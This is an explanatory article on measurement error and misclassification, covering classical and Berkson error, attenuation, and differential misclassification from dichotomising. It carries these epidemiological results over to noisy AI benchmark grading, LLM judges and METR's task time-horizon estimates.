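# Measurement error in categorised exposures and noisy AI evaluation scores: how the bias arises and when it can be corrected

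## True values, recorded values and how an AI system gets its score

Measurement error is the difference between the value a study records and the value it set out to record. Epidemiologists encounter it when people misremember what they ate or misstate their weight, and economists encounter it when households get their own income wrong. It also occurs in AI testing when an imperfect marker decides which answers count as right, as nearly always happens in large tests. Statisticians worked out the simplest cases more than a century ago, but a formula for an error in one variable gives the wrong answer when the error is in another, or when the variable is a category instead of a number.

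Suppose investigators want to learn whether obesity raises the risk of diabetes. They don't weigh the participants, but ask them to write their height and weight on a form. From these answers they compute each person's body mass index (BMI, weight in kilograms divided by the square of height in metres) and count everyone at 30 or above as obese. Obesity is the exposure, or explanatory variable, written X, and diabetes is the outcome, Y. The investigators don't observe X, only W, which is obesity according to the form.

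Now suppose a developer wants to know how often a language model answers correctly. The model answers a benchmark, a fixed set of test questions, and a second language model, the judge, marks each answer right or wrong. In *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) write θ for the true accuracy, the share of answers that are correct, and p for the share that the judge marks correct. People usually report p, the raw score. The judge's mark, like "obese" on the form, is a proxy label, a recorded label that stands in for the true one.

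### Errors in a number

Weight is a number before anyone turns it into a category, and the standard model for an error in a number is classical error:

W = X + U

Here U is random noise that averages zero and is independent of X, so the true value doesn't help predict whether the record is too high or too low. IARC's *Information bias*, a methods chapter from the World Health Organization's cancer research agency, gives the example of a laboratory that tests the same blood for cholesterol several times and gets slightly different figures that centre on the right one. Noise can arise even when nobody makes a mistake. Keogh and White (2014), in *A toolkit for measurement error correction, with a focus on nutritional epidemiology*, point out that blood pressure varies over time, so if the exposure being studied is a person's usual level, even a perfect reading on a single day is that level plus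 noise.

Berkson error turns the equation round:

X = W + U

In Berkson error, U is independent of the recorded value W. This happens when investigators give everyone in a group the same figure. IARC describes a study of children who lived near a lead smelter. The investigators measured blood lead in a random sample of the children, sorted all the children into subgroups by how far they lived from the smelter, and assigned each child the average for their subgroup. If that average is 20 units, children whose true levels are 14, 20 and 26 are all recorded as 20. The true values scatter around the recorded value, whereas in classical error recorded values scatter around the true value. *Shared and unshared exposure measurement error in occupational cohort studies* explains that classical error therefore makes recorded values more spread out than true ones, while Berkson error makes them less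 spread out. Classical error in an exposure shrinks its estimated effect, but Berkson error in simple cases does not.

Self-reports often fit neither equation, because the size of the error depends on the true value. In IARC's example of men reporting their protein intake, a man who eats about 68 grams a day reports 55 on average, and a man who eats about 158 reports 97. Asking the same man ten times and averaging his answers would reduce the noise but not the understatement.

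### Errors in a category

When investigators define obesity as a BMI of 30 or more, an error in reported weight changes a person's category only if it moves their BMI across that cutoff. Suppose two people who are 1.70 metres tall each under-report their weight by five kilograms. The one with a true BMI of 38 is still classified as obese, but the one with a true BMI of 30.4 is not. *Accuracy and usefulness of BMI measures based on self-reported weight and height* reports that most of the misclassified people in US survey data had a BMI within one unit of the cutoff.

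An error of this kind, in a variable that takes categories, is misclassification. For a yes-or-no variable in a single group of people, a two-by-two table of truth against record describes it completely. *Validation of self-reported height and weight in a large, nationwide cohort* compares what US adults reported with what staff measured. Adding up its men and women, and cutting at 30, gives these counts:

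| | Obese by self-report | Not obese by self-report | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obese by measurement | 696 | 86 | 782 |
| Not obese by measurement | 29 | 1,718 | 1,747 |

Sensitivity, written q1, is the share of truly obese people who are recorded as obese, here 696 out of 782, or 89%. Specificity, written q0, is the share of non-obese people who are recorded as not obese, here 1,718 out of 1,747, or 98%. These rates depend on both the form and the population. In a Belgian survey, *Using random-forest multiple imputation to address bias of self-reported anthropometric measures* found a similar specificity (99%) but a sensitivity of only 69%.

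For a grader, meaning whatever marks an AI answer right or wrong, sensitivity is the chance that a correct answer gets a "correct" mark, and specificity is the chance that an incorrect answer gets an "incorrect" one. Lee and colleagues illustrate their method with a judge whose sensitivity is 0.9 and whose specificity is 0.7. Give that judge 1,000 answers, 600 of them correct, and on average it will produce this:

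| | Marked correct | Marked incorrect | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 540 | 60 | 600 |
| Incorrect answers | 120 | 280 | 400 |

The true accuracy is 60% and the raw score is 66%, since 660 answers carry a "correct" mark.

Youden's index, or J, is often used to summarise the two rates in a single number. It equals sensitivity plus specificity minus one, which gives 0.87 for the weight form and 0.6 for the judge. J is also the chance that the grader passes a correct answer minus the chance that it passes an incorrect one, so it is 1 for a perfect grader and 0 for a useless one. A judge that marks everything correct has a sensitivity of 1, a specificity of 0 and a J of 0. On a benchmark where the model gets nine questions in ten right, that judge would still agree with the truth 90% of the time, so plain agreement is a poor guide to a grader's quality. *Balanced Accuracy* (2025)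 notes that J has the practical advantage of needing only yes-or-no labels, so it works for human annotators as well as for models that can attach a probability to each verdict.

Sensitivity and specificity measure how often the judge marks an answer correctly, given whether the answer is truly right or wrong. Someone who has only the marks needs the reverse, which is how likely an answer is to be right given its mark. This also depends on how many of the model's answers are right. Of the 660 answers that the judge marked correct, 540 (82%) really are. If the judge scores a weaker model with only 300 correct answers in 1,000, at the same sensitivity and specificity, the figure falls to 56% (270 out of 480).

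Misclassification is never classical error, because the error depends on the true value. If obese is coded as 1 and not obese as 0, the only possible error is −1 for a truly obese person and +1 for anyone else. Results about independent noise therefore do not carry over to yes-or-no labels without further justification.

### Where the marks on AI answers come from

*Best Practice* (2026) is guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union. It deals with what it calls automated evaluations, in which software, often a language model, grades the responses. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide by Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, sorts graders into code, models and people. In practice, these graders give four sources of proxy labels.

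The simplest scoring method is an answer key. A program compares the model's answer with a stored one and passes it if they match. Anthropic warns that such checks are brittle because they fail valid answers in an unexpected form, which lowers sensitivity. If the stored answer is wrong, the program also passes answers that repeat the mistake, which lowers specificity too.

Test suites do the same job for code. SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark built from reported bugs in popular Python software, passes a solution if the tests that used to fail now succeed and nothing that worked before has broken. Tests can be too strict or too loose. Anthropic mentions an audit of Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks, which found a task that did not say where to save a script, although the tests looked for it in one particular place. An agent could follow the instructions and still fail. A suite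 that never runs the broken part of a program is too loose and passes a bad solution.

Judges handle the answers that no key or test can cover. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) distinguishes two judging tasks. In accuracy grading, the judge marks each response individually against a rubric or an answer key to estimate θ. In preference grading, it compares several responses and picks the best one to estimate a win rate, the share of contests in which people would prefer one model's answer. Both tasks produce yes-or-no labels, so sensitivity and specificity apply to both.

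Anthropic's guide treats human raters as the gold standard and as the check on model judges. Lee and colleagues go further and define truth as the human verdict, assuming that raters agree or that a fixed procedure settles their disagreements. That is reasonable for a question like "is this reply helpful?", because there may be no separate fact for the verdict to get wrong. But for a long proof or a large piece of software, it is a stipulation. A tired expert can miss an error, in which case the expert's label is also just a proxy for whether the work is correct.

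Epidemiologists face this difficulty too. The weight study had a reference because staff can put a person on a scale. Keogh and White write about usual diet, and nobody can observe what someone eats on average over many years, so researchers rely on repeated or better measurements instead. *Reflection on modern methods* (van Smeden, Lash and Groenwold, 2020) explicitly states an assumption that most of the theory needs, which is that there is an agreed underlying reality and the record is an imperfect copy of it. Where that assumption holds and researchers can find the true values for a sample of cases, the sample can supply the counts in a two-by-two table. A sample with both trusted and proxy labels is called a calibration set in AI research and a validation sample in epidemiology.

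### Equal and unequal error rates

Error is non-differential if its rates are the same in all the groups that a study compares, and differential if they are not. The relevant groups depend on which variable has the error; for a mismeasured exposure, they are people with different outcomes. In the diabetes study, the error in recorded obesity is non-differential if the form has the same sensitivity and specificity among people with and without diabetes. A familiar cause of differential error is recall bias. Patients with cancer have spent months wondering what caused it, and may remember an exposure to pesticides that healthy people have forgotten. Recording the exposure before anyone falls ill helps, but does not guarantee that the error is non-differential. Van Smeden and colleagues give the example of family history of disease. People with a strong family history tend to report it more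 accurately, and are also more likely to fall ill later.

When the outcome is mismeasured, the groups are people with different exposures. IARC gives the example of night work and breast cancer. If women who work nights go to screening less often, doctors will miss more of their cancers, so the recorded outcome will be less complete among the exposed.

Error in the same record can be differential in one study and not in another. In the weight data, sensitivity for obesity was 84% among men and 92% among women, so a study that used those forms to compare obesity between the sexes would have a differentially mismeasured outcome. The table does not show whether the error would also be differential in a study of obesity and diabetes.

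When evaluators compare AI models, the groups are usually the models themselves. A judge might pass 95% of one model's correct answers and only 85% of another's, perhaps because the second model's style is harder to follow. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science recommends using the same criteria, rubrics and graders for every model, so that evaluators compare the outputs and not differences in how graders judged them. This is good practice, but the same grader can still have different error rates for different models, just as the same form had different error rates for women and men in the weight study.

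### Which variable has the error

According to IARC, errors in the outcome are a less common problem in cancer epidemiology than errors in the exposure. Registries usually record who developed a tumour, but researchers have to reconstruct decades of diet or workplace dust exposure from people's memories and job titles. Much of the classical theory therefore deals with a mismeasured X.

In a comparison of two AI models, the error is in the outcome instead of the exposure. The exposure is which model produced the answer, which the evaluator knows without error because they sent the questions. The outcome is whether the answer was right, which the grader can get wrong. The rule from epidemiology that random error in the exposure weakens an association therefore does not apply here.

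A benchmark score can also be used as an exposure. Suppose an analyst uses the scores of 40 models to predict how much time each model saves programmers at work. The score is then the exposure W, a noisy measure of the ability X that the analyst cares about, so the theory of mismeasured exposures applies. Some of the noise doesn't come from grading, because a benchmark has a limited number of questions and, as Anthropic notes, an agent may pass a task on one run and fail it on the next. More questions and more runs average out this part of the noise, but they don't correct for a judge that makes the same mistake every time. If the same judge also grades the result that the analyst wants to predict, both variables contain errors from the same source, which van Smeden and colleagues call dependent measurement error.

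These cases have different formulas. *Quantitative bias analysis for mismeasured variables in health research* (Gerlach-Wood, Tilling and colleagues, 2025) lists what the effect of an error depends on: whether the variable is the exposure, the outcome or something else in the statistical model, whether it is a number or a category, whether errors in several variables are linked, the kind of analysis, and whether the error is differential. Classical noise in a numerical exposure flattens a fitted line. The same noise in a numerical outcome leaves the slope unchanged on average but adds scatter around the line. When AI models are compared, however, the outcome is usually a right-or-wrong mark, and the error in such a mark cannot be classical. Even a grader with identical error rates for both models will misstate the difference between them.

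## How random error shrinks slopes, correlations and differences

Take the analyst who uses the benchmark scores of 40 models to predict how much time each one saves programmers. Suppose that time saved, Y, rises in a straight line with true ability, X:

Y = α + βX + other influences

The analyst has only the score, W = X + U, where U is classical noise. A least-squares line of Y on W has a slope equal to the covariance of W and Y (how far they rise and fall together) divided by the variance of W (how widely it spreads around its mean). The noise has nothing to do with X or Y, so it adds nothing to the covariance, which stays at β × var(X). But it does widen the spread of the scores, whose variance becomes var(X) + var(U). In a large sample, the fitted slope is therefore

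β × var(X) / (var(X) + var(U))

The fraction is the attenuation factor, which Keogh and White also call the regression dilution ratio. It lies between 0 and 1, so classical noise flattens the line but never reverses it. The line flattens because the models with the highest scores tend to be lucky as well as capable. Their true ability is closer to the average than their scores suggest, and so is the time they save.

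Suppose true ability has a standard deviation (the square root of the variance) of 10 points across the 40 models, and the noise has a standard deviation of 5 points. The factor is 100 / 125 = 0.8, so if each point of ability saves two minutes a day, the analyst will find 1.6. Now suppose a colleague uses the same benchmark, with the same noise, to study a different set of models, all close to the frontier, whose abilities have a standard deviation of only 5 points. The factor is then 25 / 50 = 0.5 and the slope is one minute. The attenuation factor depends on the population as well as the measure, so an analyst cannot simply borrow it from another study.

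The analyst can correct the fitted slope by dividing it by the attenuation factor. Keogh and White show how to estimate this factor from repeated measurements. If the errors in two measurements are independent, the slope of the second on the first estimates the factor. For a benchmark, this could mean scoring every model on two separate sets of questions. But if the same judge overrates the same models both times, that error is counted as ability, so the estimated factor is too high and the correction too small. Even a sound correction does not strengthen the evidence, because dividing by 0.8 enlarges the margin of error along with the slope.

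### Correlations

Classical noise in Y leaves the slope alone, because it changes neither the covariance nor the variance of W. It does lower the correlation, which divides the covariance by the standard deviations of both variables. Traub, in *Classical Test Theory in historical Perspective*, credits the psychologist Charles Spearman with showing in 1904 how to correct for this. The correction uses each measure's reliability, the share of its recorded variance that comes from true differences. For W, that is the attenuation factor again. Independent errors leave the covariance as it was but inflate each standard deviation, so

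observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of W × reliability of recorded Y)

and Spearman's correction divides the observed correlation by the square root. Collecting more data does not remove the need for it. As the old textbook *An Introduction to the theory of statistics* points out, no mere increase in the number of observations closes the gap between the observed and the true correlation.

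If two tests correlate at 0.60 and have reliabilities of 0.8 and 0.9, the corrected value is 0.60 / √0.72 = 0.71. If they correlate at 0.90 and both have a reliability of 0.8, the corrected value is 0.90 / 0.80 = 1.13, but no correlation can exceed 1. Chance can produce such a figure in a small sample, but in a large one it shows that an assumption is false. Either the tests are more reliable than the analyst thought, or their errors are not independent and have raised the observed correlation.

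In *Disattenuating Correlation Coefficients*, Schumacker advises reporting a corrected correlation above 1.0 as 1.0. That value is possible, but reporting it hides the evidence that the reliabilities are faulty. The same reliabilities may have raised another correlation from a true 0.5 to 0.7, which would not look wrong. Schumacker also passes on cautions from the psychologist Paul Muchinsky that corrected correlations are not directly comparable with uncorrected ones, are unsuitable for significance tests and are no substitute for precise measurement.

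Both practices occur in recent AI research. *Tracing Psychometric Inference in Large Language Models* (2026) compares the correlations between psychological scales in language models with those in people. It corrects only the human correlations, using Cronbach's alpha, which estimates a scale's reliability from how well its items agree, and cuts off any value beyond ±1. When it repeats the analysis with 16 short subscales instead of seven full scales, some alphas are too low, which inflates the human correlations and makes the models' correlations look weaker by comparison.

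*Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026) reports the observed correlations and the reliabilities alongside the corrected values, so readers can judge how much of a result comes from the correction. One of the reliabilities is 0.66, and correcting for it alone raises a correlation by 23%. The correlations are between rankings, for which Spearman's formula is only an approximation.

### Differences between groups

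Yes-or-no variables need a separate derivation. In *Misclassification in 2 × 2 Tables*, Bross (1954) noted that the chi-square test, the usual test for an association in such a table, assumes every classification is correct, and asked how errors affect its conclusions.

Start with a mismeasured outcome. If a group's true risk of disease is R, its recorded cases consist of the true cases that doctors catch and the healthy people whom they wrongly diagnose:

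recorded risk = q1 × R + (1 − q0) × (1 − R) = (1 − q0) + J × R

When the error rates are the same in two groups, subtracting one recorded risk from the other cancels the term 1 − q0 and leaves J times the true difference. *Effects of Misclassification in Epidemiologic Studies* (Gullen, Bearman and Johnson, 1968) starts from this formula. For example, if the true risks are 20% and 10%, and sensitivity and specificity are both 0.9, the recorded risks are 26% and 18%, so the difference shrinks from 10 percentage points to 8. The risk ratio, one risk divided by the other, shrinks more, from 2 to 1.44, because false positives add the same constant to both risks before the division.

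For a mismeasured exposure, the calculation runs from the record back to the truth. The positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of people recorded as exposed who really are, and the negative predictive value (NPV) is the share of people recorded as unexposed who really are. Let R1 be the risk among truly exposed people and R0 the risk among truly unexposed people. Each recorded group is a mixture of the two:

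risk among recorded exposed = PPV × R1 + (1 − PPV) × R0

risk among recorded unexposed = (1 − NPV) × R1 + NPV × R0

The difference between the observed risks is (PPV + NPV − 1) × (R1 − R0). This assumes non-differential error, which means that a truly exposed person has the same risk however the form classified them.

Predictive values depend on how common the exposure is, so the same form can do very different amounts of damage. Jurek, Greenland and colleagues (2005), in *Proper interpretation of non-differential misclassification effects*, simulated studies of 10,000 people and repeated each setting 10,000 times. In one pair of settings, the true risks are 20% and 10%, and sensitivity and specificity are both 0.8. The formulas give:

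| | 50% exposed | 10% exposed |
|---|---|---|
| PPV | 0.80 | 0.31 |
| NPV | 0.80 | 0.97 |
| PPV + NPV − 1 | 0.60 | 0.28 |
| Risk among recorded exposed | 18.0% | 13.1% |
| Risk among recorded unexposed | 12.0% | 10.3% |
| Risk ratio (true value 2) | 1.50 | 1.27 |

The averages in the simulation were also 1.50 and 1.27. When only 1,000 of the 10,000 people are exposed, the form correctly classifies 800 of them but misclassifies 1,800 of the 9,000 others as exposed, so most of the "exposed" group is unexposed. For a rare exposure, false positives therefore bias the risk ratio far more than false negatives. With 10% exposed, the average risk ratio was 1.91 when specificity was perfect and sensitivity was only 0.6, but 1.36 when sensitivity was perfect and specificity was 0.8.

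The same rules apply to numerical and yes-or-no variables. Error in the exposure multiplies the effect by the average change in the true value per one-unit change in the recorded value. This factor is the attenuation factor for a number with classical error and PPV + NPV − 1 for a yes-or-no variable. For Berkson error it is 1, so a straight-line slope does not shrink. Error in the outcome multiplies the effect by the average change in the recorded value per one-unit change in the true value, which is 1 for classical error and J for misclassification.

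If both variables contain errors, and the errors are independent, the overall multiplier is the product of the two. Gullen and colleagues give the example of a study in which half the people are exposed and every error rate is 10%. Each multiplier is 0.8, so 64% of the true difference remains. With error rates of 20%, 36% remains.

When there is no true difference, the multiplier leaves the expected difference at zero, so a significance test gives no more false alarms than usual. But true differences become easier to miss. A study needs roughly 2.8 times as many people to detect a difference that has shrunk to 60% of its size. Gullen and colleagues found it somewhat reassuring that this kind of error never makes the expected difference larger than the true one, so an investigator who still finds a difference can regard it as conservative.

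### When error does not bias towards the null

Epidemiologists have a rule that non-differential error "biases towards the null", meaning towards the value that indicates no effect (0 for a difference and 1 for a ratio). Researchers often use the rule to argue that, because their exposure data were poor, the real effect must be larger than the one they found. Jurek and colleagues trace this misuse back to at least 1958, in a paper on circumcision and cervical cancer. Equal error rates are only one of several premises the rule depends on.

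That premise requires the error rates to be exactly equal in people who fall ill and people who don't, and even a small difference can reverse the bias. Suppose 10% of 10,000 people are exposed, the true risks are again 20% and 10%, and the form has a sensitivity of 90%. With a specificity of 99% for everyone, the expected risk ratio is 1.89. If specificity is instead 96% among people who fall ill and 99% among the rest, the ratio is 2.16, above the true value of 2. The lower specificity adds only 27 people to the recorded exposed group, but all of them are cases, and the group would otherwise contain 189 cases.

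*How far from non-differential does exposure or disease misclassification have to be* (2008) gives examples of the same kind. It advises against assuming that misclassification rates are exactly equal unless this follows logically from the facts of the study. Goldberg (1975), in *The Effects of Misclassification on the Bias in the Difference Between Two Proportions*, traced most of the bias in two-group comparisons to false positives, particularly to differences between the groups' false positive rates. Cutting a noisy number into categories can create such differences even without recall bias.

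The errors must also be independent of errors in other variables. Suppose two benchmarks measure unrelated abilities, each with a reliability of 0.8, and the same judge grades both and overrates the same models on each. If the errors correlate at 0.5, the scores will correlate at 0.10 although the abilities do not correlate at all. Spearman's correction would increase the bias by raising the correlation to 0.125. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026), a comparison of 56 benchmarks, acknowledges that correlations among them could partly reflect the judge's behaviour instead of the models', because several of them use the same default judge.

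A third premise is that the exposure is the only explanatory variable with error. Studies usually also adjust for confounders, variables that affect both the exposure and the outcome. Zoh, Thomas and colleagues (2025), in *Adjusting for covariates representing potential confounders, mediators, or competing predictors*, discuss energy intake, salt and blood pressure. In their model, the exposure has no effect on the outcome, and the two correlate only because the confounder affects both. Adjusting for the true confounder would remove the correlation. Adjusting for a noisy record of it removes only a fraction of the covariance equal to the record's reliability, so at a reliability of 0.8, a fifth of the original covariance remains. Random error in the confounder therefore leaves an association between the exposure and the outcome even after adjustment, and this association is more likely to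 be statistically significant in a larger study. Keogh and White warn that if several exposures contain errors, the bias can go in any direction.

The rule also applies only to exposures with two categories. On a scale such as absent, mild, moderate and severe, it does not hold without further conditions, and non-differential error can even reverse a trend across the categories. Gullen and colleagues had expected, on intuitive grounds, that their reassuring results would carry over to such scales.

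Finally, bias is an average over many imagined repetitions of a study, so the estimate from any one study can be well above or below that average. In one set of simulations by Jurek and colleagues, half the people were exposed, the risk in the unexposed was 1%, the true risk ratio was 1.5, and sensitivity and specificity were both 0.8. The average estimate was 1.28, as the rule predicts, but 19% of the simulated studies gave a ratio above 1.5, and 9% gave one below 1, as if the exposure were protective. When the risk in the unexposed was 10%, there were many more cases and less random variation, and practically every estimate fell between 1 and 1.5.

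Some of those overestimates would have occurred even with perfect records, since an unbiased study overestimates half the time. In *Things Don't Always Go as Expected*, Whitcomb and Naimi (2020) isolate the effect of misclassification by analysing each simulated study twice, once with the true exposure and once with the recorded one. Each study had 5,000 people, about one in ten of whom were exposed, and the true risk ratio was 2. With a sensitivity of 0.95 and perfect specificity, the recorded exposure gave a higher estimate than the true exposure in 46% of studies.

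Jurek and colleagues give an example of how chance can produce an overestimate. A form has a 90% chance of detecting an exposed person, whether or not that person later falls ill, but in one study it happens to detect 92% of exposed cases and 87% of exposed non-cases. This raises the risk ratio from 2.00 to 2.04. Most such overestimates were small, and there were none in 500 studies when sensitivity and specificity were both 0.8. Jurek and colleagues conclude that, unless the confidence interval is very narrow, an investigator can say at most that the result is more likely to be an underestimate than an overestimate. Even that requires arguing that the combined bias from all sources is towards the null.

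### Task length as a noisy explanatory variable

One of the best-known measures of AI progress has an explanatory variable with substantial error. Kwa and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, estimated how long a software task an AI model can complete. They timed skilled people on each task and fitted a logistic regression, which predicts the odds of success:

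log-odds of success = β × (log h − log t)

Here t is the time people need to complete a task, and h is the model's 50% time horizon, the task length at which it succeeds half the time. The regression treats t as exact, so it does not correct for attenuation.

METR, which developed the measure, estimated how noisy the task times are in *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026). About 80% of individual timings were within a factor of three of a task's estimated true length. For tasks with no successful human timing, a researcher had estimated the length, and about 80% of these estimates were within a factor of four.

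Noise flattens the curve that relates success to task length, pivoting it around the middle of the data. The effect on the 50% horizon, the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, depends on the model. If the horizon is near the middle of the data, it hardly moves. A strong model's horizon is near the long end, and the flatter curve falls to 50% at a longer task length, so the estimate is too long. The 80% horizon tends to come out too short.

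METR tried to correct for this with SIMEX ("simulate and extrapolate"). The analyst adds noise to the task lengths, records how the horizon changes as the noise grows, and extends that trend back to zero noise. The correction lowered the 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6, then the leading model on this measure, by 36%, from about 12 hours to 7 hours 38 minutes, and raised its 80% horizon by 9%. It hardly changed the 50% horizons of models before Opus 4.5.

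These figures are rough. When METR doubled the estimated noise, the 50% horizon for Opus 4.6 rose by anywhere from 0% to 150%, and METR could not rule out a true correction anywhere between zero and 60%. When it made all models share one slope, the correction was only 6%. The type of error also matters, because SIMEX, as METR used it, assumes that recorded lengths scatter around true ones. If a researcher's estimate is a good best guess, true lengths scatter around the estimate instead (Berkson error), and SIMEX would correct for attenuation that never happened.

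Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed the data with a flexible curve instead of the straight line. They found that tasks between about 2 and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI, so a rise in the horizon from 3 to 30 minutes reflects a smaller improvement in ability than a rise from 30 minutes to 5 hours. They assumed that the human times are well measured, although 29% of the tasks have a value from an expert instead of measured times, and they did not correct for attenuation. Noise could make the curve look flatter in this range than it is, but it probably doesn't explain all of the flatness, because equal noise at all task lengths would not flatten only one part of the curve.

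Attenuation could matter more in a study of ordinary office work. In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) asked experienced workers to rate AI answers to thousands of text-based tasks and to report how long each task takes a person. A tenfold increase in duration lowered the log-odds of success by only 0.27, compared with 1.08 in Kwa and colleagues' data. Mertens and colleagues conclude that AI is improving on tasks of all lengths at once, instead of mastering short tasks first and long ones later. But random error in the reported durations would also flatten the slope.

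They did not correct the slope, but they tested whether random error could have flattened it. Starting from a true slope of −1.08, they added random error to their durations until the slope shrank to −0.27. This took a median error of 5.5-fold, which they call implausibly large, although they accept that some attenuation is possible.

The simulation probably overstates how much error is needed, because it treats the recorded durations as true and adds noise to them. If the records already contain the noise, true durations vary less than recorded ones, so less noise is needed to produce the same shrinkage. Shrinking the slope to a quarter (an attenuation factor of 0.25) takes noise with about three times the variance of the recorded durations in the simulation, but only three quarters of that variance if the noise is already in the records. The noise variance is then a quarter as large and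 the typical error on a logarithmic scale is half as large, so a median error of about 2.3-fold, the square root of 5.5, would be enough instead of 5.5-fold.

METR's figures imply a median error of about twofold when researchers estimate the length of software tasks. If the workers' reports were equally noisy, and the error were classical, the true slope would be about −0.54. That is twice the slope Mertens and colleagues found but still half of −1.08, which is also attenuated by the noise in METR's times. Mertens and colleagues found almost the same slope with durations that workers gave before and after rating the answers, but this cannot rule out noise in the durations, since someone who misjudges a task once may misjudge it the same way again. Independent estimates from other workers would show how reliable the durations are.

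## How cutting a noisy measurement into two categories makes its errors unequal between groups

The rule that random error biases an estimate towards the null requires error rates to be exactly equal in people who fall ill and people who don't. Measuring everyone in the same way, before anyone falls ill, doesn't guarantee this, though investigators often defend the assumption on those grounds. Flegal, Keyl and Nieto (1991) showed in *Differential misclassification arising from nondifferential errors in exposure measurement* that when investigators cut a numerical exposure at a threshold, the sensitivity and specificity of the resulting categories can differ between sick and healthy people, even if the noise is identical for both.

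In the study of obesity and diabetes, suppose that people misstate their weight to the same degree whether or not they will develop diabetes. Diabetes becomes more common as BMI rises, so obese people who develop it are heavier on average than those who don't, and fewer of them are close enough to the cutoff for an error to move them below it. The form therefore detects obesity more reliably among people who develop diabetes. Among people who are not obese, those who develop diabetes tend to have a BMI closer to the cutoff of 30, so an upward error is more likely to move them over it, and specificity is lower for them.

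Keogh and White point out that the recorded category therefore helps predict risk even when the true category is known. An obese person recorded as not obese is probably only just obese, and so at lower risk than most obese people. The earlier formula for a mismeasured exposure assumes no such difference in risk.

### A worked example

Suppose 4,000 people are divided equally among four true levels of exposure, and their risk of disease rises from level to level:

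| True level | People | Risk | Cases | Non-cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 0.1 | 100 | 900 |
| 2 | 1,000 | 0.2 | 200 | 800 |
| 3 | 1,000 | 0.3 | 300 | 700 |
| 4 | 1,000 | 0.4 | 400 | 600 |

The recorded level is one too high with probability 0.2 and one too low with probability 0.2, for cases and non-cases alike, except that it cannot fall below 1 or rise above 4. The investigators count levels 3 and 4 as exposed, so only errors between levels 2 and 3 put people in the wrong category. This happens to a fifth of the people at each of levels 2 and 3, and to nobody at level 1 or 4.

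Among the cases, 700 people are truly exposed, of whom 300 are at level 3. The record misses 60 of those 300, so sensitivity is 640/700, or 0.914. Among the non-cases, 1,300 people are truly exposed, but more than half of them, 700, are at level 3. The record misses 140 of those 700, so sensitivity is 1,160/1,300, or 0.892.

Specificity differs in the opposite direction. Of the 300 unexposed cases, 200 are at level 2 and the record wrongly counts 40 of them as exposed, so specificity is 260/300, or 0.867. Of the 1,700 unexposed non-cases, 800 are at level 2 and 160 cross the cutoff, which gives 1,540/1,700, or 0.906. The totals are:

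| | Truly exposed | Truly unexposed | Recorded exposed | Recorded unexposed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cases | 700 | 300 | 680 | 320 |
| Non-cases | 1,300 | 1,700 | 1,320 | 1,680 |

Epidemiologists often summarise such a table with an odds ratio, which is the number of exposed cases per unexposed case divided by the number of exposed non-cases per unexposed non-case. The true odds ratio is 3.05 and the recorded one is 2.70. The error has biased the estimate towards the null, as we would expect from the rule, even though one of the rule's premises does not hold here.

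Correcting the estimate on this false premise can make it less accurate. Suppose the investigators compare records with true levels without separating cases from non-cases, and find that sensitivity and specificity are both 0.90 (1,800/2,000). If those rates applied to each group, the recorded share of exposed people would be 0.1 plus 0.8 times the true share, so the investigators subtract 0.1 from each recorded share and divide by 0.8. This turns 68% of cases into 72.5% and 44% of non-cases into 42.5%, although the true figures are 70% and 43.3%. The "corrected" odds ratio is 3.57, which is further from the true value of 3.05 than the uncorrected 2.70 was.

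The correction overshoots because it assumes that misclassified people are typical of their true category. Truly exposed people have an average risk of 35% and truly unexposed people 15%. But everyone wrongly recorded as exposed comes from level 2, where the risk is 20%, and everyone wrongly recorded as unexposed comes from level 3, where the risk is 30%. Because these risks are so similar, swapping these people lowers the odds ratio less than swapping typical members of the two categories would. If the error had been non-differential, with sensitivity and specificity both 0.90, the odds ratio would have fallen to 2.40 instead of 2.70, and the correction reverses that larger fall.

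A check of overall agreement would not expose the problem, because the record is right for exactly 90% of both cases and non-cases. The investigators need the sensitivity and specificity for each group. With those four rates, the same calculation returns the true 70% and 43.3%. Keogh, Strawbridge and White (2012), in *Correcting for Bias due to Misclassification when Error-prone Continuous Exposures Are Misclassified*, similarly found in simulations that methods using misclassification rates performed well provided they allowed the rates to depend on the outcome. A calibration set therefore needs enough cases to estimate their rates, which is expensive when the disease is rare.

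Blas Achic, Wang and colleagues (2018), in *Categorizing a continuous predictor subject to measurement error*, note that the error rates stay equal between groups if the true risk depends only on the category, so that someone just above the cutoff has the same risk as someone far above it. They call this unlikely. For example, a BMI of 30 is a convenient cutoff, but nothing happens to the body at 30 that would make the risk of diabetes jump there and stay level on either side.

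Small departures from this condition have a limited effect on the recorded risks. Zhao and Wang (2025) prove a bound on this effect in *Simulation-free extrapolation for misspecified models induced by categorizing an error-prone continuous covariate*. If, within each true category, the average outcome of people who share a recorded category is always within Δ of the average for the whole true category, then assuming non-differential error misstates the average outcome of each recorded category by at most Δ.

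In the four-level example, Δ is 5 percentage points, because the misclassified people at level 2 have a risk of 20% and all unexposed people together have a risk of 15%. The formula predicts risks of 33% and 17% in the two recorded categories. The recorded risks are 34% and 16%, so each prediction is off by only one percentage point. But the correction magnifies these errors enough to produce an odds ratio of 3.57 instead of 3.05.

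Errors that go mostly in one direction can instead exaggerate a risk. *How Dangerous Is Obesity?* reports that using self-reported rather than measured weight and height has made the mortality risks of obesity look too high, because people understate their BMI and some are put in too low a category. Most misclassified people are close to the cutoff, so those wrongly left out of the obese category are mostly the lightest obese people. Those who remain are heavier, and so probably less healthy, than obese people as a whole.

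### Noise in a number and noise in a category

Gustafson and Le (2002), in *Comparing the Effects of Continuous and Discrete Covariate Mismeasurement*, found that the effect of cutting a noisy measurement on bias depends on the true relationship between exposure and outcome. Misclassification with equal error rates biases an estimate more than the corresponding noise in a continuous predictor. But when the outcome is linear in the exposure, cutting the predictor after the noise enters produces less bias than leaving it continuous.

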